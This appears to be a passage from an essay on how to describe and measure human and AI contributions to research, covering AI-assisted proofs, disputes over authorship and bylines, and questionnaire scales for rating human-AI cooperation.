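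It makes no sense to add these numbers up, because a higher F means more AI involvement, a higher T means more human involvement, and a higher A means a more demanding check. At the top level of A, a program carries out the check. The scales also record where an argument came from separately from how it was verified. If authors check a lemma that an AI proved, the lemma is still the AI's, but the authors have contributed a reason to believe it. A short lemma may deserve a prominent mention if it removed the main obstacle to a theorem.

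People formulated the problem in all 24 results that Tian and Narayanan classify. This is evidence that people still mostly choose the questions, but it comes from one field and from selected cases, many of them well-known conjectures. Tian and Narayanan also wonder whether authors would admit that an AI had thought of their question.

For 11 of the 24 results, the disclosures were too vague to show how people had worked with the AI, and for nine they didn't establish whether or how the reasoning had been checked. Vincent Tan is clearer about his two papers on communication channels, stating that he independently verified every statement and proof in the final versions, but this doesn't show how much the AI contributed to each proof. Dimitris Papailiopoulos posed a question about channels that lose bits and steered a group of AI agents, which developed the proofs, reviewed them and drafted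 the paper. He wrote that he didn't fully understand the proof, so Tian and Narayanan infer that the reasoning had not had a complete human or formal check when he released it.

Disclosures about different proofs of the same result occasionally come close to a comparison. The Courtade–Kumar conjecture concerns how much a single yes-or-no fact about a string of random bits can reveal about a noisy copy of it. Tian and Narayanan list four proofs from 2026. In the first, the researchers formulated the approach and ChatGPT helped to develop the proofs. In the second, researchers worked at length with a system of several AI agents. In the third, AI produced the proof under the researchers' high-level direction. The fourth is the output of an internal OpenAI model. No single account shows whether the people were necessary. The fourth proof suggests that a model could have reached the theorem with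 little human help once somebody had posed the conjecture. But the projects used different models, and OpenAI's description doesn't specify how people interacted with its model, so the fourth proof is only weak evidence about the human contribution to the other three.

A disclosure from November 2026 describes roles in more detail than most. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a fast algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points of a network, and solved a problem that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

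On the scales above, the problem would be F-0 because it was well known, and the reasoning would be A-1 if the three researchers checked it completely. The quotation doesn't show whether they prompted the model once or guided it for weeks. It does show that the people contributed mainly by making the result trustworthy and understandable, which is more informative than a statement that the AI did 95% of the work.

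### Who signs the paper

The same division of labour has started a dispute about authorship, which Quanta Magazine described in November 2026. The Leiden Declaration, signed by thousands of mathematicians, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether a byline identifies who had the ideas or who will answer for mistakes. Leaving out a model that had nearly all the ideas is misleading on the first view, but on the second, a person or a company is a better candidate than a model. Tian and Narayanan hold that using AI doesn't by itself relieve authors of responsibility for checking what they publish. They also expect that as AI produces more results, credit for discovering them will matter less and credit for formulating, checking and explaining them will matter more.

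A list of names can't convey all of this. Under the Leiden rule, readers of the spanning-tree paper would learn where its ideas came from only through the accompanying statement. Readers can't tell from a company's signature which employees, if any, contributed, or from a model's name who chose the problem or checked the proof. A separate description of roles would be better evidence of the human contribution than any byline.

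Descriptions of who contributed what depend on the honesty and memory of the people who write them. Someone who wants credit may understate the AI's part, while a company that sells the model may overstate it. Saved prompts and drafts would let others check these descriptions, although they omit the thinking that people did away from the screen.

### Asking people about the collaboration

Questionnaires can capture some of that thinking, or at least people's impressions of it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two scales for rating cooperation with an AI. One of them, the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, covers how well the AI cooperates during a single task. Its initial items were based on eight qualities of a good partner in joint work, including making its intentions visible, knowing its own limits, being reliable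 and accepting direction.

The Teaming Perception Scale covers the sense of being a team, which may develop over repeated tasks. Its three parts cover the team as a whole, the AI's support for the person, and the person's own effort and support. Attig and colleagues also wrote versions of both scales for work with a human partner, so researchers can compare how people experience working with an AI and with a colleague.

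Three studies with 409 participants in total tested the two scales, using a cooperative card game, conversations with a language model and a decision-support system. Both scales distinguished between better and worse cooperation partners, and the results of the validity checks were broadly as expected. This supports using the scales to compare AI systems from the user's point of view.

Neither scale measures the human contribution. The first rates the AI, and only one part of the second concerns what the person put in. That part draws on a theory that defines cooperation as giving something up so that someone else benefits. A physician who spends an hour arguing with a program that was right has given up her time, but she hasn't improved the diagnosis. Attig and colleagues designed both scales to capture the experience of cooperating, not its outcome, so a high rating isn't evidence of good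 performance. Felt responsibility has a similar limit, because people can feel responsible for a decision they made worse.

Researchers could test the connection by giving the second scale to people in an experiment that measures the human alone, the AI alone and the team. If people who rated their own part highly also added more to the AI's score, the ratings could serve as a quick first indication in long projects that nobody can repeat. The first scale may be more useful for finding out why a team does badly. If physicians rate a program as poor at identifying its own limits, that rating may help explain why they accept its wrong answers, and it gives developers something specific to change.
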